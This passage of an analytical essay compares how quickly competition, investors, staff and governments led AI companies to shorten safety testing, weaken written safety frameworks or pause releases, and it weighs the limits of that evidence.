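The funding conditions fit the expected range, but investors had set the timetable. OpenAI restructured about two months before SoftBank's deadline and might have moved faster if the deadline had been earlier.

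No case shows a narrative eroding a particular restraint, so ranking narratives among the slowest pressures is a guess. Companies can change what they argue in under two years. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state rules, and 18 months later Euronews ran the headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

OpenAI published safety principles within hours of Dario Amodei's November essay, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' proposals. InfoQ also reports that OpenAI had released a new safety framework on November 18 and that its chief scientist had proposed a common measure of AI capability on November 22. OpenAI had therefore prepared much of its answer before Amodei's essay appeared, and treating those few hours as its response time would greatly exaggerate his influence.

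Roughly speaking, a rival's launch, or a crisis that threatens employees and investors at the same time, can change how a company behaves within a month. Changes to written policies and ownership took longer, between about six weeks and a little over a year.

### Other triggers give another order

Someone could reasonably start the clock at a different event.

| Event | First trigger | Lag | Alternative trigger | Lag |
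|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google announces Bard | ChatGPT's launch | 68 days | Microsoft's Bing event, February 7, 2023 | −1 day |
| OpenAI's directors lose their seats | Altman's firing | 4 days | Microsoft's first investment, July 2019 | About 52 months |
| OpenAI signs with the Pentagon | The Pentagon turns against Anthropic | Under 1 day | Pete Hegseth's order on AI contracts, January 2026 | Four to eight weeks |
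| Anthropic removes its pause commitment | None | None | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | About 13 months |

With the alternative triggers, pressure from staff and investors becomes by far the slowest channel instead of one of the fastest, and the timing of the Pentagon agreement moves into the range expected of contracts.

Google's lag is negative because, as Search Engine Land noted, it introduced Bard one day before Microsoft had planned to unveil the new Bing. If Google was trying to get ahead of that event, it was responding to competition it expected, as inspection stations in Chile did. It is also possible that neither trigger set the date. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* left open whether Google had hurried the February announcement or was following its original timetable.

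One sensible rule is to measure from the latest outside event without which the company would not have acted when it did. For Google's reviews, that event is ChatGPT's release, because Google had held back its chatbots for years and began to compromise within weeks of it. Altman's firing is harder to classify because it clearly started the crisis but was the board's own decision. The competitive pressure came from Microsoft and the other investors, whose influence had grown over the previous four years.

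### Did slow pressures make the fast ones possible?

OpenAI's directors might have kept their seats through the first week if the company had not needed so much outside money. The threats made over those four days relied on Microsoft's investment, its control of OpenAI's computing and the value of employees' shares, all of which had taken years to build up. In this case, the slow pressure to raise money probably helped make the fast pressure on the board possible.

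A company can also react quickly without depending on investors or a cloud partner, as Google did. It designed its own chips and paid for them with advertising revenue, yet it made its first compromise within a month of ChatGPT's release. Google did depend on its search business, which ChatGPT seemed to threaten, so it had a product to defend.

In February 2025, by contrast, Anthropic was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round and needed other companies' computing power, but Amodei still gave the testers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more time than they had asked for. Dependence on capital and computing power is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast response.

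Laboratory evidence also suggests that fast reactions don't need years of preparation. Volunteers in the race experiment had no investors or suppliers, but they tended to answer an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced these patterns in an evolutionary model using only a few strategies that depended on what the opponent did.

The same kind of launch may still be more alarming to a company that expects to need more money soon, because it has more reason to fear losing users, even if the rival's model is no better than earlier ones were. In December 2024 OpenAI had recently raised $6.6 billion, and it complained mainly that it could not find enough computing power to meet demand. A year later, after Gemini 3 appeared, Altman used his code red memo to prepare staff for "rough vibes" and economic headwinds, according to Fortune (2025).

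### Speed, size and permanence

A fast change can be trivial compared with a slow one that affects an entire policy. OpenAI's code red began within two weeks of Gemini 3's launch, but the company soon expected to end it in January because Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. The code red would then have lasted two months at most.

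The shorter tests at OpenAI may have mattered much more. According to TechBriefly's sources, testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. Testers with less than a week would have missed them unless they had much better methods. This change could therefore have been large as well as quick, although OpenAI might be able to restore the lost weeks for the next model.

Written policies changed more slowly, but the changes affected far more promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, with help from AI models. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it weakened or removed 56 of the old policy's 69 commitments, or moved them to another document or to non-binding recommendations. OpenAI did the same to 30 of the 41 commitments in its original Preparedness Framework when it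 adopted the competitor clause.

Readers who treat every commitment as equally important will overestimate the loss of safety from these counts. One missing test for biological weapons could matter more than a dozen changes to reporting duties. Zhu also recorded a commitment as weakened even when the company had strengthened part of it, and Anthropic's rewrite left its existing safeguards in place.

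Rules have been harder to restore than testing time or caution over a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost." The reviewers were not neutral. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. But the changes are visible in the companies' own documents.

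The index's evidence ended on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their training that year. Those delays restored some restraint in practice, but not the companies' old promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down." A rule would still apply after concern about the latest incident had faded, unless the company changed it.

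Governments have restored restraint about as fast as competition has eroded it, though only briefly in the two cases here. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, the safer version of Mythos, days after its release in June 2026. OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model's abilities. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

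### Secrecy and shared causes

Many lags may be wrong because an erosion is often dated to when someone noticed it. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. Companies also disclosed changes that weakened a commitment less clearly than changes that strengthened one. In nine cases, a company changed a document but kept the same web address or version label. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

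OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Its 2025 framework kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this among the 12 changes it listed. The new text shows when OpenAI published the weaker promise, but not whether or when its staff stopped following the old one.

Published safety frameworks can mislead in either direction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scored these documents, pointed out that a company may strengthen its internal process while simplifying what it publishes, or do the reverse. Secrecy also hides what triggers a change. An investor's phone call could start one months before any rival's launch, and anyone relying on the public record would then attribute the change to the launch.

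There are also too few cases to rank five channels. Five of the eight measurable lags concern OpenAI, so apparent differences between channels may only reflect changes at one company over time. There is only one case of joint pressure from staff and investors. Even a perfect match with the predicted order, one of 120 possible, would not support the prediction if it had been worked out from these same cases, so testing it requires new ones.

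The cases aren't independent either. Between January and April 2025, DeepSeek released R1, Google dropped its promise on weapons and made some safeguards depend on rivals, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety," OpenAI's testers complained that they had only days to test, and OpenAI added its competitor clause. One event may have led to the next, or most of them may have come from a shared belief that the race had become closer.

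*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that competition often works through other mechanisms, such as testing and the timing of releases, rather than as a separate starting event. If so, naming one trigger and one main channel for each case makes the pressures look more separate than they were. For instance, fear of DeepSeek could have both shortened OpenAI's tests and encouraged its competitor clause. The two lags would then come from the same pressure, and they would differ mostly because of how long a company takes to rewrite a policy.
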